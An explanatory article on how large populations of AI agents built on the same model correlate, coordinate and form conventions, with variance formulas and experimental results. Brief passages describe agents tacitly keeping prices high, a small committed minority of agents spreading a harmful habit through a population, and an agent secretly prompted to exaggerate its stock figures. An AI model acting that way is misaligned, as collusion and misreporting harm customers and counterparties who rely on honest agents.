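# How large numbers of AI agents built on the same model behave, and how to assess and manage them

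## What it means for many agents to share one model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions for a user, such as booking a table, replying to a supplier or buying a share. A language model alone produces only text. The program around it passes some of that text to tools (a search engine, a calendar, a payment service), feeds the results back into the model and repeats this until the task ends. Researchers define the term differently, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of several existing definitions. The Index uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a person in the loop, and "chooses" here likewise does not imply that the system has a will of its own.

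Two agents share a model when they use the same trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. An agent population is all the agents that are built on one model and act in the same market or use the same resource. These agents can have different owners. For example, a thousand households might use shopping agents from dozens of apps that all call the same model.

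Copies of a model usually share more than weights. Training gives them the same tendencies, such as which brands they name first, how they weigh price against delivery time, and how they interpret an ambiguous headline. The company that builds an app also writes a system prompt, the instructions that precede every user's request, and typically gives all its agents the same tools, so they search the same index and receive the results in the same order. The differences come mostly from users, who supply their own instructions, budgets and addresses, and from memory, the notes an agent keeps from earlier tasks.

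The remaining differences between agents come from chance. At each step, the model scores every possible next word or word fragment and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then uses these probabilities to draw one option at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of an option with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). If there are only two options and their scores are one point apart, the better one comes up 73 percent of the time at T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5 and 62 percent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top option approaches 100 percent.

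A policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns what an agent sees into what it does. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, formalize it as a mapping from an input to a probability distribution over actions. The input includes everything the model is given at that moment, including the system prompt, user instructions, memory and search results. Two agents with exactly the same policy can still act differently because their inputs differ or because their random draws do. Temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, is a poor guide to how often random draws lead to different actions. An agent may phrase its reasoning differently in every run and still buy the same product.

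### Policy, information and timing

When many agents do the same thing at once, the shared model is only one possible explanation. They may have the same policy, so that similar inputs lead to similar actions. They may instead have the same information. If the forecast predicts a storm, agents on ten unrelated models will all postpone a picnic, and so would ten people. Or they may run on the same schedule. Suppose 1,000 agents each check a price once a day. If the checks are spread evenly, the seller's server receives one about every 86 seconds. If every app schedules the check for nine o'clock, the server receives all 1,000 together, even though the agents' policy is the same in both cases.

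Timing also matters because agents that act in the same second cannot see the results of each other's choices. An agent that acts an hour after the others can see that the road is full or the hotel has no rooms left.

Anyone managing a surge needs to know which of these causes is behind it. Switching half the agents to another model does little if they are all reacting to the same storm forecast, and making their choices more random does little if they all act on the same clock. Separating the causes takes care because they often occur together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tests seven models as traders, does so by subtracting each model's response to the gap between price and underlying value, then correlating what remains. Communication between agents makes the causes harder to separate. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from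 the observation that agents conform when they interact, which makes sense because each agent's output becomes part of the others' input.

### Why a shared policy can be harmless

Suppose 1,000 agents each decide every night whether to run a job on the same computing service, and their shared policy gives "run" a probability of one half. Nobody can predict what any single agent will do, but if the agents choose independently, their deviations largely cancel and the total varies little. It averages 500 jobs, with a standard deviation of about 16, so it falls between roughly 468 and 532 on 95 nights in 100. A service with room for 550 jobs would overflow on fewer than one night in a thousand.

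Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, make the same argument for N agents that compete for a resource with capacity C. If each agent requests a unit with probability C/N, and the draws are independent, expected demand equals capacity and an operator can calculate in advance how often demand will exceed it. Under those conditions, it is safe for every agent to use the same random policy. They think problems start when agents reason in similar, nearly deterministic ways about the same recent history ("it was empty the last two times, so it will probably be empty now") and so request the resource at the same time.

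Independence protects only against large swings in the number of jobs, though. If the shared policy gives "run" a probability of 0.9, about 900 jobs arrive every night, and a service with room for 550 fails every night. The builder can find this fault in the average by running one agent many times, and can correct it by changing the probability. Correlation is harder to catch because it is a property of pairs of agents, so it can't be detected by watching one agent, however long the builder watches.

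### How correlation changes the total

Now suppose all 1,000 agents read the same evening bulletin on electricity prices. The bulletin raises each agent's probability of running its job to 0.66 on cheap nights and lowers it to 0.34 on expensive nights, and the two kinds of night are equally common. Each agent still runs its job on half of all nights, as before, and the draws within a night are still independent. But the total is now near 660 on cheap nights and near 340 on expensive ones, and almost never near 500. The service with room for 550 overflows on every cheap night. The policy, meaning the rule that maps inputs to probabilities, is the same on both kinds of night. The total changes because the shared input moves every agent's probability in the same direction, and independent draws cannot cancel that shift.

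Action correlation, written r, measures how closely two agents' actions move together across situations, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). In the bulletin example, it equals the variance of the shared probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability of acting, which gives 0.16² / 0.25, or about 0.1. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general version for agents' errors. Each error has a part common to all agents and a part specific to one, and the correlation is the common part's share of the total variance.

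The variance of the number of agents who act, A, then follows from adding up the pairs. Each of the N agents contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance, r p(1 − p). Together:

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the part in front of the bracket is 250, and its square root, about 16, is the standard deviation for independent agents. At r = 0.1, the bracket is 100.9 and the standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 159, although a correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible. This happens because the sum contains 1,000 variances but 999,000 covariances, so even small covariances can together outweigh the variances.

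Mori and Johnson derive this formula for AI agents and offer it as an explanation for the overloads in their experiments. Each experiment had only three or four agents, and Mori and Johnson call tests with 100 to 1,000 agents critical. The algebra holds for any number of agents, but the value of r in a large working population is still unknown.

A thousand survey interviews in ten villages carry less information than a thousand across a country, because neighbors resemble each other. Leslie Kish's design effect, from 1965, converts N correlated observations into the number of independent ones whose average would be equally variable. That number is N / [1 + (N − 1)r], where r is the average correlation between pairs of observations. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* applies this to teams of agents. For 1,000 agents at r = 0.1, the formula gives 9.9, so in relative terms their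 total varies about as much as if ten independent agents were each deciding for a hundred others.

Adding agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number approaches 1/r as N grows. Real populations are already well past a thousand. Anthropic says it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters, September 17, 2026). The count doesn't separate versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so it is an upper limit on how many of those agents shared one set of weights. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. These figures can't be used to estimate r, but they give a realistic N for the formula.

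| Action correlation r | Standard deviation, 1,000 agents | Standard deviation, 30,000 agents | Independent agents equivalent to 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 87 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 1,502 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 4,744 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 316 | 9,487 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 418 | 12,550 | 1.4 |

*The number who act, when each agent acts with probability 0.5.*

Increasing the number of independent agents from 1,000 to 30,000 shrinks the typical swing from 1.6 percent of the population to 0.3 percent. If the agents' choices are correlated at r = 0.1, the swing stays at about 16 percent. Operators who are used to demand from ordinary customers becoming smoother as their numbers grow can't expect the same from correlated agents.

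The high values in the table are plausible, at least for judgments. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.696 among agents on one model, in simulated markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. Across these market sizes, the equivalent number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, close to what the formula predicts, and the market's accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent, no better than one agent alone. Agents on different models still had a correlation of 0.40. The cross-model comparison used models of seven to nine billion parameters, much smaller than those behind leading commercial agents in 2026, so the exact values may not apply to the larger models. Even for a single model, r depends on the task, how much of the input is common, and how strongly that common part affects the policy.

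The formula tells capacity planners the typical size of the swings but not how often large ones occur. Suppose that on nine nights in ten the 1,000 agents draw independently, while on the tenth a piece of news makes them all run their jobs or all wait, with equal probability. The correlation is still 0.1 and the standard deviation still 159, as with the bulletin, but most nights show only small swings. A week of testing could easily miss the nights when all the agents act together.

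### Matching and spreading out

So far, a large swing has been harmful because the service had limited capacity. In other situations, it helps when agents make the same choice. If two friends lose touch in a strange city and each asks an agent to suggest a meeting place, they benefit only if both agents name the same one. Drivers choosing between two equally good roads, however, benefit if their agents split between them.

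Ballestero and colleagues reduce the contrast to two games in which two players choose from the same list of n options. In the coordination game, both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. In the divergence game, the payoffs are reversed. A player who picks uniformly at random can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/n in the coordination game and (n − 1)/n in the divergence game, whatever the other player does. With five options, that is 20 percent versus 80 percent, so diverging is much easier than coordinating for players without any shared habits.

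A shared model reverses this. Two copies with the same instructions and no randomness always give the same answer, so they earn the highest possible payoff when they need to match and the lowest when they need to differ. Actual models fall between that extreme and the uniform draw, but lean toward agreement. Across 16 models, copies of the same model that were simply asked to name a city or a color agreed 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for people.

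Randomness helps agents spread out but makes it harder for them to meet. If 1,000 drivers' agents each flip a fair coin to choose between two roads, each road gets about 500 cars. If ten agents each flip a coin to choose between two meeting places, all ten end up in the same place only about once in 500 attempts. So neither a higher nor a lower temperature is better in general. In tests by Ballestero and colleagues, raising the temperature reduced agreement in both games, which helped in one and hurt in the other.

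Many everyday tasks include some decisions where agents benefit from matching each other and others where matching hurts them. A grocery agent benefits from using the same product names and payment format as every other agent, but does worse if it asks for the same delivery slot. It makes sense to sort an agent's decisions by type before asking whether its similarity to other agents is a problem. The sorting also depends on whose gain counts. When sellers' agents settle on the same high price, the sellers gain and their customers pay more.

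## Measuring how alike agents of one model behave

The variance formula requires a value for r, and estimating r requires running the model many times and comparing its choices. The simplest measure to start with is the agreement rate, the chance that two independent agents give the same answer to the same question. Measuring it doesn't require access to the weights, so a seller or a supervisor can do it as well as the provider.

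Suppose N fresh copies answer one question, and m_k of them give answer k. Then:

Agreement rate = Σ m_k(m_k − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The numerator counts the ordered pairs of runs that match, and the denominator counts all ordered pairs. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (2026), a writer asked three Claude models to buy coffee beans from the same saved list of 20 products, 50 times each. Opus 5 picked the same medium roast 48 times. That gives 48 × 47 = 2,256 matching pairs out of 50 × 49 = 2,450, or 92 percent, whether or not the other two picks matched each other. The formula subtracts 1 from each count so that no run is paired with itself. Without this, 50 runs with 50 different answers would score 2 percent instead of zero. To compare two different models, the tester multiplies their shares for each answer and adds up the products.

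Fifty runs still leave considerable sampling error. If a model splits 70 to 30 between two answers, the true agreement rate is 58 percent, and the standard error of the estimate is about 5 points. Increasing the number of runs to two hundred halves the standard error.

### Setting up the test

The tasks should be decisions the agents will make in use, such as which plumber to call or which delivery slot to request. Each run needs a new session with no memory of the others, and the same system prompt, tools and temperature as the product customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, warns against treating API responses as a stand-in for what consumers see, and recommends repeated sampling in the consumer product.

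Language models tend to favor options that appear early in a list. If every run receives the options in the same order, high agreement may reflect a preference for the top of the list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how far sellers can influence AI shoppers, balances product positions across all its conditions for this reason. Shuffling the options separates preference for a product from preference for its position. A tester who wants to predict how a real population will behave should also run the unshuffled version, since agents in that population will usually see the same order.

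Before counting, the tester has to merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City". An agreement rate means little without a comparison, because some questions have an obvious answer. Putting the same questions to people and to other models shows how much of the agreement comes from the question and how much from the shared model. Finally, the tester repeats the test, rewarding the agents first for matching and then for differing, to see whether they can adjust when their similarity matters.

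### Agreement with and without rewards

Ballestero and colleagues ran this test in November 2025 on 16 models and 301 people in the United States. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a month, a disease or a car manufacturer, because a list of options could have favored the ones near the top. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of three treatments, for 28,800 responses in all. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was acceptable. The coordination game rewarded matching answers, and the divergence game rewarded different ones. People played with other people and could earn a $1 bonus. The models' instructions mentioned a reward, but they received no payment.

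| Treatment | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking (no reward for matching or differing) | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination (matching pays) | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Divergence (differing pays) | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

*Average agreement rates across the 12 questions.*

Copies of one model agreed more often than people under every treatment, but they also changed their answers in the direction the rewards favored. When asked for any positive number, the models answered "1" in 5.8 percent of responses. When rewarded for matching, they answered "1" in 78.8 percent. Ballestero and colleagues call agreement without any reward "primary monoculture" and the adjustment to rewards "strategic monoculture."

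Agents adjust far too little when they need to differ. Copies won the divergence game 73 percent of the time, while people won 96.5 percent of the time. Picking uniformly at random from n options guarantees a win rate of (n − 1)/n, which is 96 percent for the letters of the alphabet and 92 percent for the months of the year. Copies therefore did worse than they would have by picking at random.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. When the game rewarded differing answers, agreement among copies ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model that hardly reacted to the rewards. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less when matching was rewarded (79 percent) than in the picking task, where any answer would do (89 percent). One possible reason is that the prompts for the two games included an instruction to think thoroughly, while the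 picking prompt did not. Comparisons between picking and either game therefore mix the effect of the reward with the effect of longer reasoning. The comparison between the two games does not have this problem. Average agreement was 72 percent when matching was rewarded and 27 percent when differing was rewarded.

Counting distinct answers is a poor substitute for measuring the agreement rate. In the divergence game, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 24 distinct answers per 50 runs, more than the 19.5 from people, yet pairs of its runs matched 14 percent of the time because it repeated a few answers often, alongside many rare ones.

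Most models' written reasoning also included a sensible strategy. Ballestero and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify this reasoning. Strategies suited to the divergence game, mainly choosing something obscure, were 68 percentage points more common in that game than in picking, but agreement fell by only 31 points. Two copies that both try to choose an obscure city can easily choose the same one.

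Pairs of models that agreed often without a reward also tended to agree often in both games, so the picking treatment can serve as a simple first screen. The agreement rates need to be measured again for each new model, because all 16 models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, and those that reason at length before answering were already better at diverging than the others.

### What moved the agreement rate

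Ballestero and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. In the first variation, they asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one from its list uniformly at random. Two copies that both followed this procedure agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in the ordinary divergence game. Agreement fell to 4 percent when one copy followed the procedure and the other played the ordinary game. So the models had plenty of valid answers to choose from, and part of the improvement in the mixed pairing came from giving the two copies different instructions.

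In the ten models where temperatures could be compared, agreement fell at the highest setting, but the drop was not statistically significant, and people were still better at diverging. The lowest setting raised agreement significantly under all three treatments.

Telling the models that they faced an identical copy of themselves changed their reasoning more than their choices. Average agreement rose by 1.7 points in the game that rewarded matching and fell by 2.0 points in the game that rewarded differing, but neither change was statistically significant. However, models that do not reason at length improved significantly in the game that rewarded differing.

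Personas are a common way to make simulated agents more varied. The experimenters gave each run the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of 50 actual participants. This moved the models somewhat closer to people, but people remained far better at diverging. Among pairs of different models, personas did not help with diverging and made coordination worse. Giving agents their users' demographic profiles will therefore not by itself produce a human-like spread of choices. Budgets and explicit wishes may have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test them.

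### Why models randomize poorly

A language model without tools can make a random choice only by sampling from its next-word probabilities, which reflect the text that training made likely. When asked to flip a coin, it is more likely to answer "heads" than "tails". Saying that the coin is fair doesn't necessarily make the two answers equally likely. Separate runs can't balance each other either, because no run has access to the others' answers.

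*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports an extreme case. Meta's Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, and gave a few tails only at 1.5. Gemma and Llama 3.1 never answered tails at any setting. People have a weaker form of this bias. More than 80 percent of the sequences they invent begin with heads, but tails soon follow. The ChatGPT models gave more varied answers and refused more often.

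The temperature formula shows why raising the temperature does so little here. Suppose the score for heads is 8 points above the score for tails. Tails comes up about 3 times in 10,000 at T = 1 and about 5 times in 1,000 at T = 1.5. That makes tails 14 times as likely, but a user would still see heads almost every time. A much higher temperature would bring the odds closer to even, but it would also even out the odds for every other word, and the text would become incoherent. Ballestero and colleagues had to exclude some models from their temperature test because the extreme settings made the output unintelligible.

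The 12 percent agreement in the listing experiment is newer evidence of the same weakness. Two copies drawing uniformly from identical lists would have agreed about 2 percent of the time, given 12 months, 26 letters and 100 entries for each of the other ten questions. The 2025 models were much better at choosing randomly than Llama 3 was at flipping coins, but they still favored some entries on their own lists.

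### Erratic answers and a skewed total

A chatbot can give different answers to the same shopping question, which may cast doubt on how alike copies of a model are. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. According to Search Engine Land, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100.

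Recommendations also differ between models. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude differed on which brands to recommend about two-thirds of the time across 215 commercial prompts. Even models from the same company can differ. In the coffee test, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favored a dark roast, while Opus 5 favored a medium roast. The three Claude models did not all settle on the same item in any of six product searches.

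This evidence rules out a million agents all returning identical text, but requiring two whole lists to match is a very strict test of similarity. Suppose a model builds its answer from ten brands, including one of them 90 percent of the time and each of the other nine 50 percent of the time, all independently. Two answers then contain the same set of brands with probability 0.82 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.16 percent, so the advice looks close to random to a single user. Across a million users, however, the favored brand appears in about 900,000 answers, with a standard deviation of only 300, while each rival appears in about 500,000. Users could not detect this gap from their individual answers.

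The volunteers' results fit this pattern. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that how often a brand appeared across many queries was more consistent than its position in the list. A tester should therefore compare the parts of the output that have consequences. If an agent buys one product, the tester can compare which product it buys and ignore differences in wording or in the runners-up. If an assistant only advises a person, the tester should also compare how it presents its recommendations. The audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79 percent of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews.

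### From agreement to correlation

Sensitivity to context can also look like diversity. In shopping experiments by the MIT Media Lab, prices, ratings, short persuasive messages and the order of options swayed agents far more than they swayed people. If every user's context differs, some of these effects will cancel out. But a text that reaches many agents, like the bulletin on electricity prices, can push them all the same way.

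*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that irrelevant reviews swayed all five models it tested. The models had to choose the product that met a stated rule, sometimes after seeing reviews of features irrelevant to that rule. These reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the inferior product. Products that violated a hard requirement were chosen 13.5 percentage points more often. Changing which product the review discussed moved the choice by about 17 points, while replacing criticism with praise moved it by only about 2. If the 13.5-point effect carried over to a million agents that all retrieved the same review, they would make 135,000 additional wrong purchases.

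Repeating one fixed prompt can't detect correlation between agents, however many times the tester runs it. It measures agreement on a single input, which can be high even when the correlation is zero. If 96 percent of agents buy the medium roast every day, whatever the news or the reviews, two agents picked at random will make the same choice at least 92 percent of the time, but the roaster's sales will barely change from day to day. Correlation appears only when the input changes and the agents' probabilities change with it.

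To estimate r, the tester runs the copies in many situations, drawn to resemble those the agents will meet together, and computes the agreement rate in each. Call the average of these rates A. Then the tester pools all the runs to find the overall share of each answer, and adds up the squares of those shares to get C, the agreement expected between two agents in unrelated situations. For a yes-or-no choice:

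r = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The agents that read the bulletin can serve as a check. They run their jobs with probability 0.66 on cheap nights and 0.34 on expensive nights, so the agreement rate is 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.551 on both kinds of night. They run on half of the nights overall, so C is 0.5 and r is 0.051 / 0.5, or about 0.1, the same value as before. With more than two options, the formula gives a weighted average of the correlations for the separate options.

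Testing more situations is more useful than running each situation more times. If one situation in ten makes all the agents act together, a test with seven randomly chosen situations has a 48 percent chance of including none of these. With 30 situations, the chance falls to 4 percent.

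## Using shared conventions and focal points when agents need to match

The similarity that leads agents to choose the same delivery slot is useful when two agents have to pick the same option and can't talk. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the human version of this problem in 1960. Two friends lose each other in New York and can't get in touch. Any meeting place will do as long as both go there, so the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one place over another. People look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) loosely defines a focal point as a way of playing that "jumps out at players" as clearly right.

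Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied such problems experimentally in 1994. They asked people open questions, and those who earned money for giving the same answer as a partner matched far more often than those who could give any answer. Ballestero and colleagues made the same comparison with language models.

Focal points depend on labels that mean something to both sides, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) attributes that meaning to context the players already share. If the friends saw the possible meeting places only as identical dots on a blank page, no place would stand out. Two people share part of their context, such as maps, films and earlier visits, but two copies of a model share everything they learned in training, so both usually rank the same station first. That is why copies can match 72 percent of the time without exchanging a message.

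### When the link between two agents fails

Suppose a wholesaler's agent and a retailer's agent lose their connection just before exchanging stock lists. Each has to save its list tonight, and tomorrow a program will merge the two files only if they are in the same format. Both agents call the same model, which in this situation chooses CSV with probability 0.7, JSON with probability 0.2 and XML with probability 0.1. If each agent samples one answer, they match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with 0.33 if each chose uniformly at random. If each agent takes the most probable option, they match every time. The builder can arrange this by running the model several times and keeping the most frequent answer.

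The same rule backfires when the agents run on different models. Suppose the retailer's agent runs on another model, which gives JSON a probability of 0.7, CSV 0.2 and XML 0.1. Single draws match 29 percent of the time, but two agents that always take their own top option never match.

Copies of the same model can also fail to match when their inputs differ. An agent that has spent the day reading JSON files may favor JSON. The problem is worse with meeting places, because one agent's memory may mention its user's favorite café while the other's doesn't. An agent that needs to match should decide from information both sides have, such as the city and the time, and ignore its user's tastes. Telling agents that they face a copy of themselves hardly changed agreement in tests by Ballestero and colleagues, so it is not a dependable fix. A builder who can foresee the failure should write a fallback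 into both agents' instructions, such as "if the link fails, use CSV". This also works when the agents run on different models.

### How a population settles on a convention

Builders can't foresee every case, and agents that meet repeatedly can develop conventions that nobody wrote down. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a naming game. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. At every step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same ten letters, listed in random order. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five games but didn't mention a wider population, and no reward depended on what the whole group did.

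Populations of each of the four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) converged on a single letter. Three did so within 15 population rounds, or about 30 games per agent. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also converged in a similar number of rounds.

How often isolated copies agree does not show which name a population will settle on. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents without any memory chose each about equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose M 5,016 times in 10,000. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3, all 40 of Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 of Llama 2 settled on M. So did 26 of 40 Claude populations, but this is weak evidence of a bias, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

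Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents responded to their own history. Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first game repeated the name 99.4 percent of the time, and those that failed switched 97.3 percent of the time. This habit would have favored neither name if the agents had treated the two alike. But an agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85, while an agent that played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q with probability only 0.45. Averaged over the most common histories, the probability of M in the third game was 0.56. More agents then succeeded with M and repeated it, which made their later partners more likely to succeed with M too.

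### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population had converged on one name, the experimenters added agents that always used the other, to find the smallest minority that could convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
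| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

*Committed agents needed to change an established convention, from Flint Ashery and colleagues.*

Comparable experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 percent. Some models have higher thresholds and others lower, and for three of them the threshold depends heavily on which name the population currently uses. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside push. These thresholds are rough because they come from three to ten runs each, but the difference between 1 agent in 48 and 16 in 24 is too large to be noise. So a company trying to spread its own data format, or an attacker trying to spread a harmful habit, could succeed with very few agents if the model's preference for the existing convention is weak. A supervisor can't detect that weakness from the population's behavior, because every agent uses the same name until the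 minority arrives.

### What group size changes

In the naming game, agents see only their own recent partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that see everyone. The experimenters gave half the agents one arbitrary label and half another. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others with their current labels and replied with the label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Across ten models, the probability of choosing the first label followed nearly the same curve, with GPT-3.5 Turbo the one poor fit:

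P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first label minus the share supporting the second, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first label, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that label 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 60 percent at β = 1 and 77 percent at β = 3.

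Physicists use the same curve to describe magnets, and their theory predicts when a group will agree. When β is below 1, the group stays near an even split. When β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size (about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000), the group quickly reaches full agreement. In between, most agents lean the same way but some keep dissenting, and full agreement would take impractically long in a large group. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

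For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The GPT-4 Turbo timings with 1,000 agents come from a single run. The version published in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also reports a critical size above 1,000 for advanced models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and critical size tends to rise with capability, which suggests that current models can agree in larger groups.

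Researchers disagree about why the limit exists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. In its tests, agents always followed a 75 to 25 percent majority, whatever the size of the group, but became worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major difference in simple counting tasks when they varied the length of the list. A builder could test the perception account by giving agents a tally instead of a list, which should let larger groups agree if the account is right.

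In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game and varied the number of agents. They used four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Running a model for every game would have been too expensive, so they recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory of up to five games and simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

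Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on "White" or "African", "African" won 59.9 percent of the time with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A simple random walk shows how a small bias can produce this pattern. If a population starts evenly split, one agent switches at a time, and 52 percent of switches go toward word A, the probability that A eventually takes over is 1/[1 + (0.48/0.52)^(N/2)], which is 60 percent for 10 agents, 98 percent for 100 and almost exactly 100 percent for 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and the bias determines the result.

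Populations can also drift away from their agents' first choices. Individual Llama 3.1 agents with no memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". So two populations with the same model and task can reach opposite outcomes just because one is larger. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two of the word pairs, large Llama populations stopped reaching agreement.

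The two lines of research seem to disagree about whether size helps because their agents had different information. Agents that read a list of everyone's choices find it harder to agree as the list grows. Agents that respond only to recent partners have no such list to misread, and their shared drift settles the outcome more reliably in a larger population. Builders who want a convention to form in a large population therefore have some reason to prefer pairwise contact.

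Neither result extends to tasks where members have to do different things. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a guessing game that gave players feedback only on the group's combined result. As groups grew, performance often fell more for agents than for people. Some people kept one guess for the whole game, which left fewer players to adjust. No agent did this, and many agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target.

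### Relying on another agent's policy

A settled convention saves agents from negotiating. If every supplier's agent sends invoices in the same format, a buyer's agent can prepare for that format before the first invoice arrives. De Marzo and colleagues count this predictability among the benefits of coordination. But predictability can also hurt customers if it lets sellers' agents keep prices high without communicating with each other.

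Agents that share a model can also predict each other's choices before any convention exists, because each can run its own model on the situation its counterpart faces. In the file-format example, a single run predicts the counterpart's choice correctly 54 percent of the time, which is the agreement rate. Many runs would show that CSV is the most likely choice, and predicting CSV is right 70 percent of the time. No prediction can do better, because the counterpart's choice is partly random.

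Predicting a counterpart is enough when both sides want to match, but not when one side can gain by breaking the pattern. Suppose the wholesaler and the retailer each report either their true stock or an exaggerated figure. If both are honest, each earns 2, and if both exaggerate, each earns 1. If only one exaggerates, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Each side therefore earns 1 more by exaggerating, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary game theory predicts that both will exaggerate.

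In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code before acting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of IsMeBot, a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two IsMeBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining IsMeBot exaggerates, and the owner who switched earns at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching alone, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

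Two agents with the same weights resemble two IsMeBots, but each agent's program also includes its system prompt, its user's goals, its memory and its tools. IsMeBot would not cooperate with a version of itself that differed by one harmless comment, so it would certainly not cooperate with an agent that had another user's instructions. A test that compared only the weights would instead be too lenient, because it would accept an agent whose prompt tells it to exaggerate.

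Shared weights also don't deter either side from changing its agent's instructions, and the two agents act alike only while those instructions match. In a program equilibrium, changing one program changes how the other acts. But if the retailer secretly adds "exaggerate" to its agent's prompt, the wholesaler's agent can't see the change and stays honest, so the retailer earns 3.

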